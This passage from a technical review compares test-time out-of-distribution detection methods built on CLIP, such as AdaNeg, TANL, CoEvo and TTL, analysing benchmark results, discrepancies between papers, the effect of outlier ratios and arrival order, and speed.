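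| NegLabel | 1.91 | 20.53 | 35.59 | 43.56 | 25.40 | 94.21 |
| CSP | 1.54 | 13.66 | 29.32 | 25.52 | 17.51 | 95.76 |
| CLIPScope | 1.29 | 15.56 | 28.45 | 38.37 | 20.9 | 95.30 |
| AdaNeg | 0.59 | 9.50 | 34.34 | 31.27 | 18.92 | 96.66 |
| OODD on NegLabel | 0.85 | 12.94 | 30.68 | 30.67 | 18.79 | 96.00 |
| DCAC on CSP | 1.20 | 10.18 | 25.29 | 20.62 | 14.32 | 96.60 |
| TTL | 0.42 | 7.18 | 15.86 | 26.39 | 12.46 | 97.29 |
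| CoEvo on CSP | 0.46 | 4.68 | 25.83 | 12.78 | 10.94 | 97.85 |
| CoEvo on NegLabel | 0.53 | 4.42 | 23.51 | 12.42 | 10.22 | 97.95 |
| TANL | 0.42 | 3.53 | 21.90 | 13.38 | 9.81 | 97.97 |

AdaNeg removes about a quarter of NegLabel's false positives, and TANL and CoEvo remove about 60%. The online prototypes from *Respecting Modality Gap* have a false positive rate of 12.79%, between those of DCAC and CoEvo.

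CSP, Chen and colleagues' word list with invented labels such as "white creature", has no memory, yet its average FPR95 is lower than AdaNeg's and OODD's. But AdaNeg has a higher AUROC than CSP, 96.66% against 95.76%, and does better on both halves of OpenOOD. The FPR95 order also reversed when Tang and colleagues ran the two methods to measure speed, with AdaNeg at 17.10% and CSP at 21.33%. Going by the published figures, words chosen in advance can do about as well as the earliest memories did.

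Adaptation also helps when it starts from CSP's words, as DCAC lowers CSP's FPR95 by 3.2 points. CoEvo does slightly worse when it starts from CSP's list instead of NegLabel's, so the quality of the starting list matters little once CoEvo adds its own words and images.

Gains depend heavily on the starting detector. OODD lowers FPR95 by 18 points when added to MCM and by 6.6 points when added to NegLabel, yet the NegLabel version ends up better. DCAC lowers it by about 18 points on MCM and by 3.2 points on CSP. A method with a large improvement over MCM may therefore be weaker than one with a small improvement over CSP.

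The gains hold across several CLIP networks. On four networks, TANL's average FPR95 was between 9.52% and 10.37%, while NegLabel's was between 24.81% and 30.70%. With the ResNet-50 version, AdaNeg averaged 22.48%, against NegLabel's 30.70%.

Zhang and colleagues also list methods that train on labeled or synthetic images. The best of them, SynOOD, has an average FPR95 of 14.27%, which TANL beats without labeled data. But most of these trained detectors score each image on its own, while TANL learns from thousands of unlabeled test images, about half of them outliers.

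### Where the gains are large and where they vanish

About 90% of AdaNeg's average gain over NegLabel comes from SUN and Textures. AdaNeg lowers FPR95 from 20.53% to 9.50% on SUN, but only from 35.59% to 34.34% on Places. Both datasets consist of scenes, so the general type of image does not explain the difference. With ResNet-50, AdaNeg's FPR95 on Places was 43.19%, slightly worse than the 42.60% that Zhang and colleagues measured for NegLabel.

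AdaNeg looks better on the same test when measured by AUROC, which rose from 91.64% to 94.55% on Places. It evidently corrected the order of many pairs of ID images and outliers while leaving the hardest third of the outliers above the FPR95 threshold. Places is also the hardest set for TANL and CoEvo, and it accounts for more than half of their remaining false positives.

Near-OOD images are harder still. The next table shows results on OpenOOD with ImageNet-1k as the ID set, all in percent.

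| Method | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 69.45 | 75.18 | 23.73 | 94.85 |
| CSP | 73.14 | 74.88 | 21.52 | 95.87 |
| AdaNeg | 67.51 | 76.70 | 17.31 | 96.43 |
| CoEvo on CSP | 66.88 | 74.65 | 14.47 | 96.70 |
| CoEvo on NegLabel | 64.64 | 75.37 | 15.24 | 96.50 |
| TANL | 60.06 | 84.53 | 17.21 | 96.43 |

AdaNeg lowers near-OOD FPR95 by only two points, and CSP raises it by nearly four. An invented CSP label such as "white creature" fits listed dog breeds just as well as unlisted ones. CoEvo lowers FPR95 by almost five points when it starts from NegLabel's words, but its AUROC barely changes and stays below AdaNeg's. TANL is the only method in the table that clearly improves both measures. Its FPR95 is about the same as ANTS's and higher than the online prototypes' 52.86%.

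TANL's near-OOD advantage over AdaNeg comes mostly from SSB-hard, where its FPR95 is 62.51%, against 74.91% for AdaNeg. On NINCO the figures are 57.61% and 60.10%. Among the far-OOD sets, TANL, the best method on this benchmark, does about ten points worse than the older AdaNeg on OpenImage-O (39.95% against 29.81%) but makes up for it on Textures.

TANL's lead over AdaNeg is little more than a point on the CIFAR datasets, compared with 7.5 points on ImageNet. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, AdaNeg lowers near-OOD FPR95 by 12 points to 59.07%, and TANL reaches 57.74%. With CIFAR-10, NegLabel scores 28.75%, AdaNeg 20.40% and TANL 19.31%. One possible reason for the smaller lead is that Zhang and Zhang gave AdaNeg 70,000 negative labels for CIFAR, about as many as TANL has in its whole corpus, so choosing words carefully helped less.

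Wu and colleagues also added DCAC to MCM on five smaller tasks with other lists of classes. FPR95 fell from 30.05% to 11.79% for a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and from 86.11% to 68.93% for CIFAR-100. The gains were smaller for human actions (23.28% to 18.19%), aircraft models (13.92% to 11.19%) and CIFAR-10 (15.09% to 12.73%).

Zhang and colleagues also tested more varied ID images, adding corrupted versions, drawings and other renditions, and a newly collected set to the usual ImageNet photographs. This made detection harder for all the methods. NegLabel's FPR95 was 76.25% on near-OOD and 33.30% on far-OOD, and TANL's was 68.71% and 22.48%. TANL's gain over NegLabel shrank from 9.4 to 7.5 points on near-OOD but grew from 6.5 to 10.8 points on far-OOD.

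### Chest X-rays and CT scans

Both groups also tried medical images. The ID set contains chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients and healthy people, and the two outlier sets contain CT scans and X-rays of hands. The hands are easy. NegLabel accepts 0.56% of them, AdaNeg 0.11% and TANL none. On the CT scans, the results look dramatic:

| Method | FPR95 on CT scans (%) | AUROC on CT scans (%) |
|---|---|---|
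| NegLabel | 100 | 63.53 |
| AdaNeg | 100 | 93.48 |
| TANL | 39.06 | 93.94 |

AdaNeg has an FPR95 of 100%, the worst possible, and TANL's is much lower, but their AUROCs are almost equal. An FPR95 of 100% means that the lowest-scoring 5% of chest X-rays rank below every CT scan. Those X-rays account for 5 of the 6.5 points by which AdaNeg's AUROC falls short of 100%. The other 95% of X-rays therefore score higher than CT scans in about 98% of comparisons. A threshold that accepted a few percent fewer X-rays would probably reject nearly all the CT scans.

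AdaNeg's memory thus made a large difference that does not show in its FPR95, and TANL's advantage comes mostly from a small group of unusual X-rays. NegLabel does fail, since its AUROC is not far above the 50% of random guessing. Results on one ID set and two outlier sets are weak evidence about medicine.

### Training prompts on the stream instead

*TTL* gives each ID class a second prompt that starts as a copy of the ordinary one ("a photo of a" followed by the class name). Gradient descent changes only the vectors for the opening words, leaving the class name and both CLIP encoders frozen, so that the second prompts come to resemble the outliers in the stream.

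An existing detector first labels each image in a batch as ID or outlier, using a threshold that splits the scores into two compact clusters. TTL then computes the share of the softmax that falls on the second prompts, which is high for an image that resembles them. Training raises this share for presumed outliers and lowers it for presumed ID images. The loss divides each group's contribution by its fraction of the images, so if a tenth of the images are presumed outliers, each of them counts nine times as much as a presumed ID image.

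Some presumed outliers are really ID images, and training on them would pull the prompts towards the ID classes. TTL therefore splits the presumed outliers into two clusters again, by their softmax share on the second prompts. It raises the share for the higher cluster and lowers it for the lower one, which is more likely to contain misplaced ID images. Unlike the first split, this one depends on what TTL has learned.

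A fixed-size bank keeps the learned text vectors farthest from any ID class name. The final score is the original detector's score minus a multiple of the image's highest cosine similarity with a vector in the bank.

TTL's average FPR95 of 12.46% is lower than AdaNeg's but higher than those of CoEvo and TANL, neither of which trains anything. TTL has the best result on Places, 15.86% against TANL's 21.90%, but on Textures it accepts twice as many outliers as TANL. TANL's dictionary may explain the difference on Textures, because it contains "polka dot" and "grating", while every TTL prompt has to include the name of an ID class. These comparisons are across papers, since neither paper tested the other's method.

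### Why one method has several results

The same detector on the same four outlier sets often has different averages in different papers. The table gives average FPR95 in percent.

| Method | Zhang and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | *TTL* | Tang and colleagues, speed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 43.93 | 42.63 | 42.77 | |
| NegLabel | 25.40 | | 26.10 | 25.25 |
| CSP | 17.51 | 17.51 | 17.51 | 21.33 |
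| AdaNeg | 18.92 | | 19.22 | 17.10 |
| OODD | 18.79 | 24.79 | 23.64 | |
| AdaND | 16.00 | 16.00 | 24.50 | |

OODD's two main figures are for different detectors. Zhang and colleagues quote 18.79% for the version that Yang and colleagues built on NegLabel, while Wu and colleagues quote 24.79% for the version built on MCM. *TTL* reports 23.64%, probably from a new run of the MCM version, since the two sets of results are close on every outlier set. DCAC and OODD are ten points apart in Wu and colleagues' table, but the gap would be 4.5 points with the NegLabel version of OODD.

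Reported results differ most for AdaND, which trains a small detector during testing, at 16.00% and 24.50%. Its result may depend on the details of the stream because the detector learns from the stream. Zhang and colleagues' table also has a copying error in AdaND's row, where the iNaturalist and SUN entries repeat NegLabel's figures. The printed average is instead consistent with the 4.19% and 17.08% that Wu and colleagues report for those datasets.

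Tang and colleagues report three different figures for NegLabel: 25.40% in their main table, 24.97% in their ablation and 25.25% in their speed test. The main table apparently takes its baselines from earlier papers, and the other figures come from new runs. In the new run, CSP was 3.8 points worse than in the main table and AdaNeg 1.8 points better, which reversed their order.

OpenOOD results also vary between papers. NegLabel's far-OOD FPR95 is 23.73% in the papers on AdaNeg, TANL and CoEvo, but 27.34% in the ANTS paper. Tang and colleagues report a near-OOD FPR95 of 73.14% for CSP, while Wu and colleagues' results for the two near-OOD sets average 75.88%. Results on outlier sets with the same name can also differ between benchmarks. AdaNeg's FPR95 on Textures is 31.27% on the four-set benchmark and 21.40% on OpenOOD, probably because the two benchmarks use different selections of images.

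The variation that papers report between runs is much smaller than the disagreements between papers. TANL's FPR95 varied by 0.01 points over three shuffles, and AdaNeg's AUROC by 0.05. But shuffling changes only the order of the images. Papers also differ in their code, prompts and choice of images, and these differences change results by a fraction of a point to several points. The gap of 0.4 points between TANL and CoEvo is therefore too small to rank them. The gap of about 9 points between TANL and AdaNeg is much larger than most of the disagreements.

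Some headline claims also mix percentage points with relative percentages. Zhang and Zhang's 6.48% reduction in FPR95 for AdaNeg is in percentage points (from 25.40% to 18.92%), while Tang and colleagues' 45.98% reduction for CoEvo is relative (from 18.92% to 10.22%, or 8.7 points). Tang and colleagues say they are comparing CoEvo with the strongest baseline, but the 45.98% is relative to AdaNeg. CSP has the lowest FPR95 among the baselines in their table, and the reduction relative to CSP would be 42%.

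### Settings chosen on the test benchmark

A method's settings should be chosen on data that plays no part in the final test, but in this literature they often aren't. Zhang and colleagues chose TANL's number of words, queue length, gap and batch weight "based on analysis on ImageNet", and their tuning curves use the same OpenOOD sets on which they report results. Tang and colleagues varied CoEvo's weights, margin and number of new words on the ImageNet benchmark. Zhang and Zhang used 70,000 negative labels for CIFAR instead of 10,000 because the larger number worked better there.

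Yang and colleagues were more careful and used separate validation images to choose how many neighbours OODD's first score considers. For ImageNet, those images came from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the far-OOD test sets. The validation and test images do not overlap, but a user who meets an unknown kind of outlier would have no comparable images for tuning.

Tuning probably explains only a small part of the gains. TANL kept its ImageNet settings for CIFAR and the medical images and still outperformed NegLabel and AdaNeg there. DCAC outperformed plain MCM over wide ranges of cache size, correction strength and cut-off. But tuning could explain small differences between methods, since a method with several settings tuned on the test sets could easily gain a point over another.

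### Speed

CLIP has to encode every image whichever detector is used, so a fair measure of a method's speed is the time it adds to its starting detector. The last column gives the published speeds converted to milliseconds.

| Method | Starting detector (images per second) | With the method (images per second) | Added time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCAC | 523 | 511 | 0.04 |
| TANL | 592 | 527 | 0.21 |
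| AdaNeg, Zhang and Zhang | 592 | 476 | 0.41 |
| AdaNeg, Tang and colleagues | 962 | 504 | 0.94 |
| CoEvo | 962 | 408 | 1.41 |

TANL adds about half as much time as AdaNeg. Tang and colleagues measured more than twice as much added time for AdaNeg as Zhang and Zhang did, even though Tang and colleagues' graphics card runs NegLabel faster. Batch size may be part of the reason, since Tang and colleagues used 128 images and Zhang and Zhang used 256. CoEvo is the slowest method here but still handles over 400 images a second, so it would be too slow only for very fast streams.

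With ResNet-50, TANL processes 790 images a second and has an average FPR95 of 10.37%. Despite the added time, this makes it faster and far more accurate than NegLabel with the larger B/16 CLIP network.

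## What happens when outliers are rare or common

Nearly half of the images in the benchmark streams are outliers. A camera that sorts parts on a production line would see far fewer, while a plant-recognition app that people point at anything might see mostly outliers. The proportion of outliers affects what a method stores in memory, and therefore how well it works.

### AdaNeg at six mixtures

Zhang and Zhang tested AdaNeg at six ratios of ID images to outliers, using ImageNet training images as ID and SUN images as outliers. For ratios from 1:100 to 10:1, they combined 40,000 SUN images with between 400 and 400,000 ID images. For 100:1 and 1000:1, they used all 1.28 million ID images with 12,800 and 1,280 outliers. The table gives FPR95 in percent. The last column is for AdaGap, the variant that adjusts its admission rule to the mixture.

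| ID images : outliers | NegLabel | AdaNeg | AdaNeg with AdaGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:100 | 22.42 | 21.00 | 20.50 |
| 1:10 | 21.11 | 12.49 | 12.22 |
| 1:1 | 20.99 | 9.81 | 9.73 |
| 10:1 | 20.92 | 15.61 | 12.98 |
| 100:1 | 21.48 | 20.71 | 15.61 |
| 1000:1 | 23.69 | 26.28 | 18.43 |

AdaNeg's gain over NegLabel is largest, at 11.2 points, when in-distribution images and outliers are equally common. As outliers become rarer, the gain shrinks to 5.3 points at a 10:1 ratio and 0.8 points at 100:1, and at 1000:1 AdaNeg is 2.6 points worse than NegLabel. The gain also shrinks when outliers are more common, to 1.4 points at 1:100.

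The reversal at 1000:1 amounts to about 33 of the 1,280 outliers. NegLabel's scores do not depend on the mixture, yet its FPR95 is 2.7 points higher at 1000:1 than at 1:1, so samples of this size are noisy. The steady decline from 1:1 to 1000:1 is stronger evidence than the last row alone.

### Why the memory fills with the wrong images

Zhang and Zhang attribute the decline to a growing proportion of misclassified images in the memory. A calculation with invented error rates shows how this happens. Suppose AdaNeg stores 60% of outliers and 1% of ID images as outliers, and 90% of ID images and 5% of outliers as ID. The table shows what share of the images stored on each side of the memory belongs there.

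| ID images : outliers | Outlier rows, correct (%) | ID rows, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:100 | 100 | 15 |
| 1:10 | 100 | 64 |
| 1:1 | 98 | 95 |
| 10:1 | 86 | 99 |
| 100:1 | 38 | 100 |
| 1000:1 | 6 | 100 |

Only the 1:1 stream keeps both sides above 90%, which fits the peak in AdaNeg's gain. The detector makes errors at the same rate at every ratio, but the number of ID images and outliers it has to sort changes. At 1:1, 400 ID images and 24,000 outliers enter the outlier rows, compared with 12,800 ID images and 768 outliers at 1000:1.

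The 100:1 and 1000:1 streams contain the same 1.28 million ID images, so NegLabel makes the same mistakes on them in both. The 1000:1 stream just has a tenth as many real outliers to offset those mistakes. At these invented rates, almost 13 images per ID class would be misplaced, more than the ten slots each class has for correctly stored images.

Misplaced images distort the scores of later images that resemble them. If a few unusual huskies are stored in the outlier rows, other huskies get lower sample-adaptive scores. The threshold must then drop to keep accepting 95% of ID images, so more outliers pass.

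The calculation counts every admitted image, but once a row is full, AdaNeg keeps only the lowest-scoring ones, which may remove some of the mistakes. The experiment also changes the stream's length along with the ratio. A stream of 10,000 ID images and 10 outliers would have the same proportion of wrong admissions as the longest stream but only 100 misplaced ID images, so the damage might be milder.

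### Adjusting the admission rule to the mixture

AdaGap estimates the share of ID images in the stream and makes admission stricter for the rarer kind. It keeps a record of how the NegLabel score sorted the last 10,000 images and divides the number sorted as ID by the number sorted either way. If *m* is this estimated share and *S* is an image's NegLabel score, the rule is

$$\text{outlier if } S<0.5\,\big(1-\max(0.5,\,m)\big),\qquad \text{ID if } S\ge 1-0.5\,\min(0.5,\,m)$$

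At *m* = 0.5, the cut-offs are AdaNeg's usual 0.25 and 0.75. At *m* = 0.9, an image must score below 0.05 to enter the outlier rows, while the ID cut-off stays at 0.75. At *m* = 0.1, the outlier cut-off stays at 0.25 and the ID cut-off rises to 0.95.

AdaGap improves AdaNeg most where ID images dominate. It lowers FPR95 by 2.6 points at 10:1, by 5.1 at 100:1 and by 7.9 at 1000:1, where the result is again better than NegLabel's. (AdaGap's 15.61% at 100:1 is also plain AdaNeg's figure at 10:1, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.) At 1:100, AdaGap lowers FPR95 by only half a point. That stream has 400 ID images for 1,000 classes, so most ID rows could not receive a real example even if admission were perfect.

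The estimate of *m* comes from the same NegLabel scores that put the wrong images in the memory. With the invented error rates above, a stream with no outliers would give *m* = 0.90/0.91, or 0.989, and an outlier cut-off of 0.0055. AdaGap stops storing outliers only when *m* is exactly 1, so it would keep storing the ID images with the lowest scores. At 1000:1, the estimate would be 0.988 instead of the true 0.999, and the cut-off would be more than ten times what the true value would give.

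Larger errors are possible when NegLabel handles the ID classes badly. If it sorts 60% of ID images as ID and 30% as outliers, and the stream contains no outliers, the estimate is 0.67 and the cut-off is 0.17, not much stricter than AdaNeg's usual 0.25. AdaGap therefore protects least when NegLabel misjudges the most ID images.

Near-OOD images cause the opposite error. If half of the stream is outliers, and NegLabel sorts 40% of them as ID and only 20% as outliers, the estimated ID share is 0.86. The cut-off falls to 0.07, and AdaGap excludes many of the outliers that NegLabel recognised. Zhang and Zhang tested the mixtures only with SUN, whose scenes NegLabel sorts fairly well, and they did not test AdaGap with a wrong estimate.

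They also do not specify whether the record uses the ordinary or the adjusted cut-offs. If it uses the adjusted ones, a rise in *m* would reduce the number of images counted as outliers, which would raise *m* further.

### CoEvo's mixture test

Tang and colleagues ran a similar test on CoEvo with much shorter streams. They combined 10,000 SUN images with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ImageNet images, and 10,000 ImageNet images with 1,000 or 100 SUN images. The table gives FPR95 in percent under the ratios printed in their paper.

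| ID images : outliers, as printed | NegLabel | CSP | AdaNeg | CoEvo on NegLabel | CoEvo on CSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:100 | 23.00 | 20.00 | 28.00 | 17.00 | 14.00 |
| 1:10 | 20.50 | 18.00 | 14.00 | 6.70 | 7.50 |
| 1:1 | 21.55 | 16.78 | 8.01 | 5.27 | 5.58 |
| 10:1 | 25.92 | 19.50 | 10.08 | 5.76 | 6.15 |
| 100:1 | 19.69 | 17.95 | 17.40 | 14.77 | 15.38 |

The first and last rows don't match their labels. A single test with 100 outliers can produce only whole percentages. The 100:1 row should have 100 outliers but contains no whole percentages, while the 1:100 row should have 10,000 but contains only whole percentages. The 1:10 figures are all multiples of 0.1, as they would be in a test with 1,000 outliers.

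Either the ratios are in reverse order, or the calculation swapped the roles of ID images and outliers. A reversed order would agree better with the AdaNeg experiment, in which Zhang and Zhang found the larger gain over NegLabel at 1:10. As printed, AdaNeg gains 6.5 points over NegLabel at 1:10 and 15.8 points at 10:1. If the order is reversed, AdaNeg is worse than NegLabel at 100:1, where outliers are rare, but that difference is based on five images out of 100.

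Both versions of CoEvo have lower FPR95 than the other methods in every row, so that result holds however the labels should be read. CoEvo's advantage over NegLabel also shrinks from 16.3 points at 1:1 to 6.0 and 4.9 points in the two outermost rows. The test has no 1000:1 stream, the ratio at which AdaNeg clearly fell behind NegLabel.

### What the other designs would do with rare outliers

In a stream without outliers, ANTS (Zhu et al.) would still treat some images as outliers, so its language model would describe unusual ID images. It might describe a photograph of a husky as "a dog pulling a sled over snow", which would become a negative label and lower the scores of other huskies.

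DCAC admits about 5% of ID images to its caches. In a stream with 1000 ID images for every outlier, it would admit about 50 ID images per outlier, so outliers would make up at most 2% of admissions.

CLIPScope has no stored images to contaminate, but its counters help only when there are outliers to count. If ID images are spread evenly over the classes and there are almost no outliers, the counters grow at similar rates and barely affect the ranking. CLIPScope would then perform about as well as it does without counters, which is worse than NegLabel.

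TTL gives extra weight to whichever group is smaller, the presumed ID images or the presumed outliers. With the error rates from the AdaNeg illustration and 1000 ID images per outlier, 94% of the presumed outliers would be ID images, and each presumed outlier would count about 93 times as much as a presumed ID image. TTL splits the presumed outliers a second time to catch such mistakes, but at this ratio it would have to find a few real outliers among many false ones.

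### AdaND: a small detector trained during testing

Cao and colleagues' experiments with AdaND include streams with no outliers, although the method is not training-free. AdaND leaves CLIP unchanged and trains a single linear layer, with about 1,000 parameters, to separate ID images from outliers. It gets the training labels by splitting MCM's scores, computed at a temperature of 0.01, with the automatic threshold that CoEvo also uses. The layer learns from 128 images at a time. AdaND relies on CLIP's decisions for the first ten training steps, then switches to the layer's.

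Cao and colleagues require a decision on each image as it arrives, so they measure accuracy instead of FPR95. ID accuracy is the share of ID images that the system accepts and assigns to the right class. Outlier accuracy is the share of outliers that it rejects. They combine the two accuracies, *a* and *b*, in a harmonic mean, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is low if either accuracy is low.

The comparison includes three earlier adaptation methods. Tent updates CLIP's normalization layers to make its predictions more confident. SoTTA is similar but learns only from the images on which CLIP is most confident. TPT adjusts the text prompt separately for each image and then resets it. All three first use MCM's score to filter out presumed outliers. The table gives percentages with ImageNet as the ID set, averaged over the four standard outlier sets. The first row shows ID accuracy because a stream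 without outliers has no outlier accuracy, and the other rows show the harmonic mean.

| Share of outliers | Unchanged CLIP | Tent | SoTTA | TPT | AdaND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ID accuracy) | 47.68 | 49.86 | 49.82 | 46.12 | 63.96 |
| 25% | 63.66 | 63.43 | 61.63 | 62.91 | 72.62 |
| 50% | 64.77 | 57.66 | 59.47 | 64.25 | 73.09 |
| 75% | 65.50 | 45.89 | 54.68 | 65.21 | 71.52 |

Tent gets much worse as outliers become more common. On CIFAR-10, it falls from 88.66% when a quarter of the images are outliers to 42.93% when three quarters are, while unchanged CLIP stays at about 86%. AdaNeg stores examples of both ID images and outliers, so a shortage of either weakens it. Tent and SoTTA learn only from presumed ID images, so the main danger for them is outliers that pass the filter.

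Cao and colleagues tested this explanation by changing which images the methods learned from. On CIFAR-10, with outliers making up half the images, unchanged CLIP had a harmonic mean of 86.47%. Tent reached 89.34% when it learned only from true ID images, 77.78% with the ordinary filter and 69.41% with no filter. Outliers often produced gradients ten times as large as those from ID images, so a few that passed the filter early could change the network a lot. Later outliers then scored higher, and more of them passed the filter.

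TDA, a training-free method that stores test features to improve classification, scored 64.84% on ImageNet, almost the same as unchanged CLIP's 64.77%. This suggests that a memory built to classify in-distribution images does little to detect outliers.

### Streams with no outliers

An automatic threshold handles a stream of ID images badly, as the first row of the table shows. According to Zhang and Zhang, MCM classifies about 66% of ImageNet images correctly when it accepts every image. With a threshold that always splits the scores into two groups, ID accuracy falls to 47.68%. Training a detector on that split lowers ID accuracy further, to 37.54% for AdaND without its added noise images.

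With one noise image for every eight test images, ID accuracy rises to 63.96%. Other kinds of noise work about equally well.

However, noise images are much easier to recognise than real outliers. If the threshold is based on noise images, real outliers may be classified as ID. With NINCO, a near-OOD set, AdaND rejected 77.99% of outliers without added noise and 55.70% with it. The harmonic mean fell from 61.12% to 57.82%, below the 59.97% of unchanged CLIP. Adding noise more often makes this worse. With ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, as ID, AdaND rejected 81.06% of outliers with one noise image for every eight test images, but only 36.45% with one for every two.

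The tests also cover no outlier rates between 0% and 25%. A stream with 1% outliers would contain about twelve noise images for every real outlier, so AdaND might learn mainly to recognise noise. The NINCO result makes this a reasonable worry, at least for outliers that resemble the ID classes.

The share of outliers can also determine whether AdaND's detector can safely learn from its own labels. Cao and colleagues tried training the detector on its own decisions instead of CLIP's. On CIFAR-10, this raised the harmonic mean slightly at 50% and 75% outliers but lowered it from 92.43% to 74.31% at 25%. On ImageNet at 25% outliers, the harmonic mean fell from 72.62% to 23.30%. They therefore kept CLIP's labels, which the detector cannot change.

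### False alarms when outliers are rare

FPR95 is measured at a threshold that rejects 5% of ID images. When outliers are rare, these rejected images can far outnumber all the outliers. The next table applies the FPR95 figures from the AdaNeg experiment to streams with 100,000 ID images, of which the threshold rejects 5,000.

| ID images : outliers | Outliers present | Outliers rejected by NegLabel | Outliers rejected by AdaNeg with AdaGap | Outliers among AdaGap's rejections (%) |
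|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 100,000 | 79,010 | 90,270 | 95 |
| 10:1 | 10,000 | 7,908 | 8,702 | 64 |
| 100:1 | 1,000 | 785 | 844 | 14 |
| 1000:1 | 100 | 76 | 82 | 1.6 |

When ID images outnumber outliers 1000 to 1, the detector rejects 50 ID images for each outlier present. Someone who checked every rejected image would look through about 5,080 to find 82 outliers, or 76 with NegLabel. Even with an FPR95 of zero, only 2% of the rejected images would be outliers.

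To keep false alarms to at most one per outlier at this ratio, the threshold would have to accept 99.9% of ID images. FPR95 is a poor guide to how many outliers would pass at that threshold, because that number depends on the lowest-scoring 0.1% of ID images. In the chest X-ray test, NegLabel and AdaNeg accepted every CT scan at the 95% threshold, so they would also accept every one at the looser 99.9% threshold.

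AUROC has a similar problem. AdaNeg's AUROC on SUN is 97.44%, so on average 2.56% of ID images score below a randomly chosen outlier. In a stream with 1,000 ID images per outlier, about 26 ID images would therefore look more like outliers than the real one. AdaNeg would probably do worse than that, because its AUROC was measured on a stream with nearly equal numbers of ID images and outliers.

When outliers greatly outnumber ID images, most of the accepted images can be outliers. At an ID-to-outlier ratio of 1:100, a stream with 1,000 ID images has 100,000 outliers. AdaNeg with AdaGap accepts 950 of the ID images and 20,500 of the outliers, so only about 4% of the images it accepts belong to a listed class.

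## What happens when the order of arrival changes

A stream can be half outliers overall and still contain none for long stretches. A plant-recognition app might receive only plants all morning, then hundreds of pet photos when a school class tries it out. Researchers use three different tests to support claims that a method is robust to order. Some shuffle the same mixture several times, some sort the stream so that all in-distribution images or all outliers come first, and some change the type of outlier partway through. A method can do well on one test and badly on another.

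### Shuffling the same mixture again

Zhang and Zhang shuffled AdaNeg's test data three times, and its AUROC stayed between 96.64% and 96.69%. In *TTL*, the range was 97.2% to 97.34%. TANL's FPR95 varied by 0.01 points. Each paper cites its own figures as evidence that its method is robust to the order of the test data.

The figures are almost no evidence about the effect of real arrival orders, because all shuffled streams are alike. If half of the images are outliers, a batch of 256 contains 128 outliers on average, and about 95% of batches contain between 112 and 144. The chance that a shuffle puts 1,000 ID images in a row at the start is about one in 10³⁰¹. The memory therefore receives nearly the same mixture throughout every run. AdaNeg's results are almost guaranteed to be stable, because its memory ends up with the same contents in any order.

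### All ID images first, or all outliers first

Zhang and colleagues also ran TANL on fully sorted streams. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| Method and order | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel, any order | 1.91 | 20.53 | 35.59 | 43.56 | 25.40 |
| TANL, shuffled | 0.42 | 3.53 | 21.90 | 13.38 | 9.81 |
| TANL, ID images first | 2.97 | 8.35 | 29.63 | 24.91 | 16.47 |
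| TANL, outliers first | 2.74 | 9.06 | 36.00 | 19.14 | 16.73 |

On average, TANL keeps just over half of its gain over NegLabel in both sorted orders, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it still clearly outperforms NegLabel. But the average gain depends on SUN and Textures. On iNaturalist, TANL is worse than NegLabel in both sorted orders, and with ID images first it accepts about seven times as many outliers as it does on the shuffled stream. On Places, it is slightly worse than NegLabel when the outliers come first.

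The likely cause is that TANL puts images in the wrong queue when only one kind arrives. During a run of ID images, the automatic threshold still divides the scores into two groups, so the lowest-scoring ID images enter the outlier queue and replace the initial noise images. TANL then picks words that fit those ID images, which lowers the scores of similar ones and lets more outliers pass at the 95% threshold. NegLabel already rejects 98% of the iNaturalist images, so TANL has little room for gains there that could offset this loss.

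During a run of outliers, the highest-scoring ones enter the ID queue, so TANL ranks words by how well they separate one group of outliers from another. Sorting the stream also exposes any drift in the scores, because the pooled ranking compares ID images and outliers that TANL scored with different word lists.

The threshold adjusts more slowly than the queues. TANL computes it from the last 20,000 scores, while each queue holds only 300 images. When outliers follow a long run of ID images, the first 300 outliers can replace the whole outlier queue but make up only 1.5% of the score history.

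The online prototypes from *Respecting Modality Gap* are much less affected by sorting. Their average FPR95 stayed within a point of the shuffled result in both sorted orders. TANL is three points better than the prototypes on shuffled streams and three points worse on sorted ones.

Two features of the prototype method probably help. It admits images only when their NegLabel score is extreme, and a run of only ID images or only outliers cannot change that score. It also shrinks its update steps separately for ID images and outliers, based on how many of each it has admitted. The first outlier after 50,000 ID images therefore still moves the outlier prototypes by a full step, if few ID images have been admitted as outliers by mistake. TANL differs from this method in its admission rule, its starting contents and how it discards images, and no experiment isolates which difference matters most.

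### Outliers that change over time

In a third test, Zhang and colleagues fed TANL the four outlier sets one after another, in four different orders, without resetting its queues. The table gives FPR95 in percent for each set.

| Sequence | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queues reset before each set | 0.42 | 3.53 | 21.90 | 13.38 | 9.81 |
| iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures | 0.45 | 4.75 | 22.16 | 14.91 | 10.56 |
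| SUN, Places, Textures, iNaturalist | 0.46 | 3.65 | 21.37 | 15.09 | 10.14 |
| Places, Textures, iNaturalist, SUN | 0.45 | 5.28 | 21.67 | 15.33 | 10.68 |
| Textures, iNaturalist, SUN, Places | 0.47 | 4.69 | 21.30 | 13.51 | 9.99 |

The paper reports an average of 11.68% for the sequence that starts with Places, but the four results in that row average 10.68%. With this correction, changing the outliers worsens TANL's average by less than a point in every sequence. Most of the loss occurs on Textures when it follows Places and on SUN when it follows iNaturalist, which each worsen by one to two points. Places does slightly better than after a reset in two of the three sequences where it follows SUN, perhaps because both sets consist of scenes and the words chosen for one also fit the other.

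This test is easier than it looks because each stretch still mixes ID images with outliers, so neither queue runs short of real examples. Zhang and colleagues also report a separate FPR95 for each outlier set, probably with a separate threshold. If the scores drift when the outliers change, a user with one threshold for the whole stream could see a larger drop in performance than the table suggests.

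### How the memories discard old images

A full memory has to discard older images to make room for a new type of outlier. TANL discards the oldest image in the queue. If half the images in each batch of 256 are outliers and TANL stores all of them, three batches are enough to replace the whole outlier queue, which is consistent with the small losses in the table.

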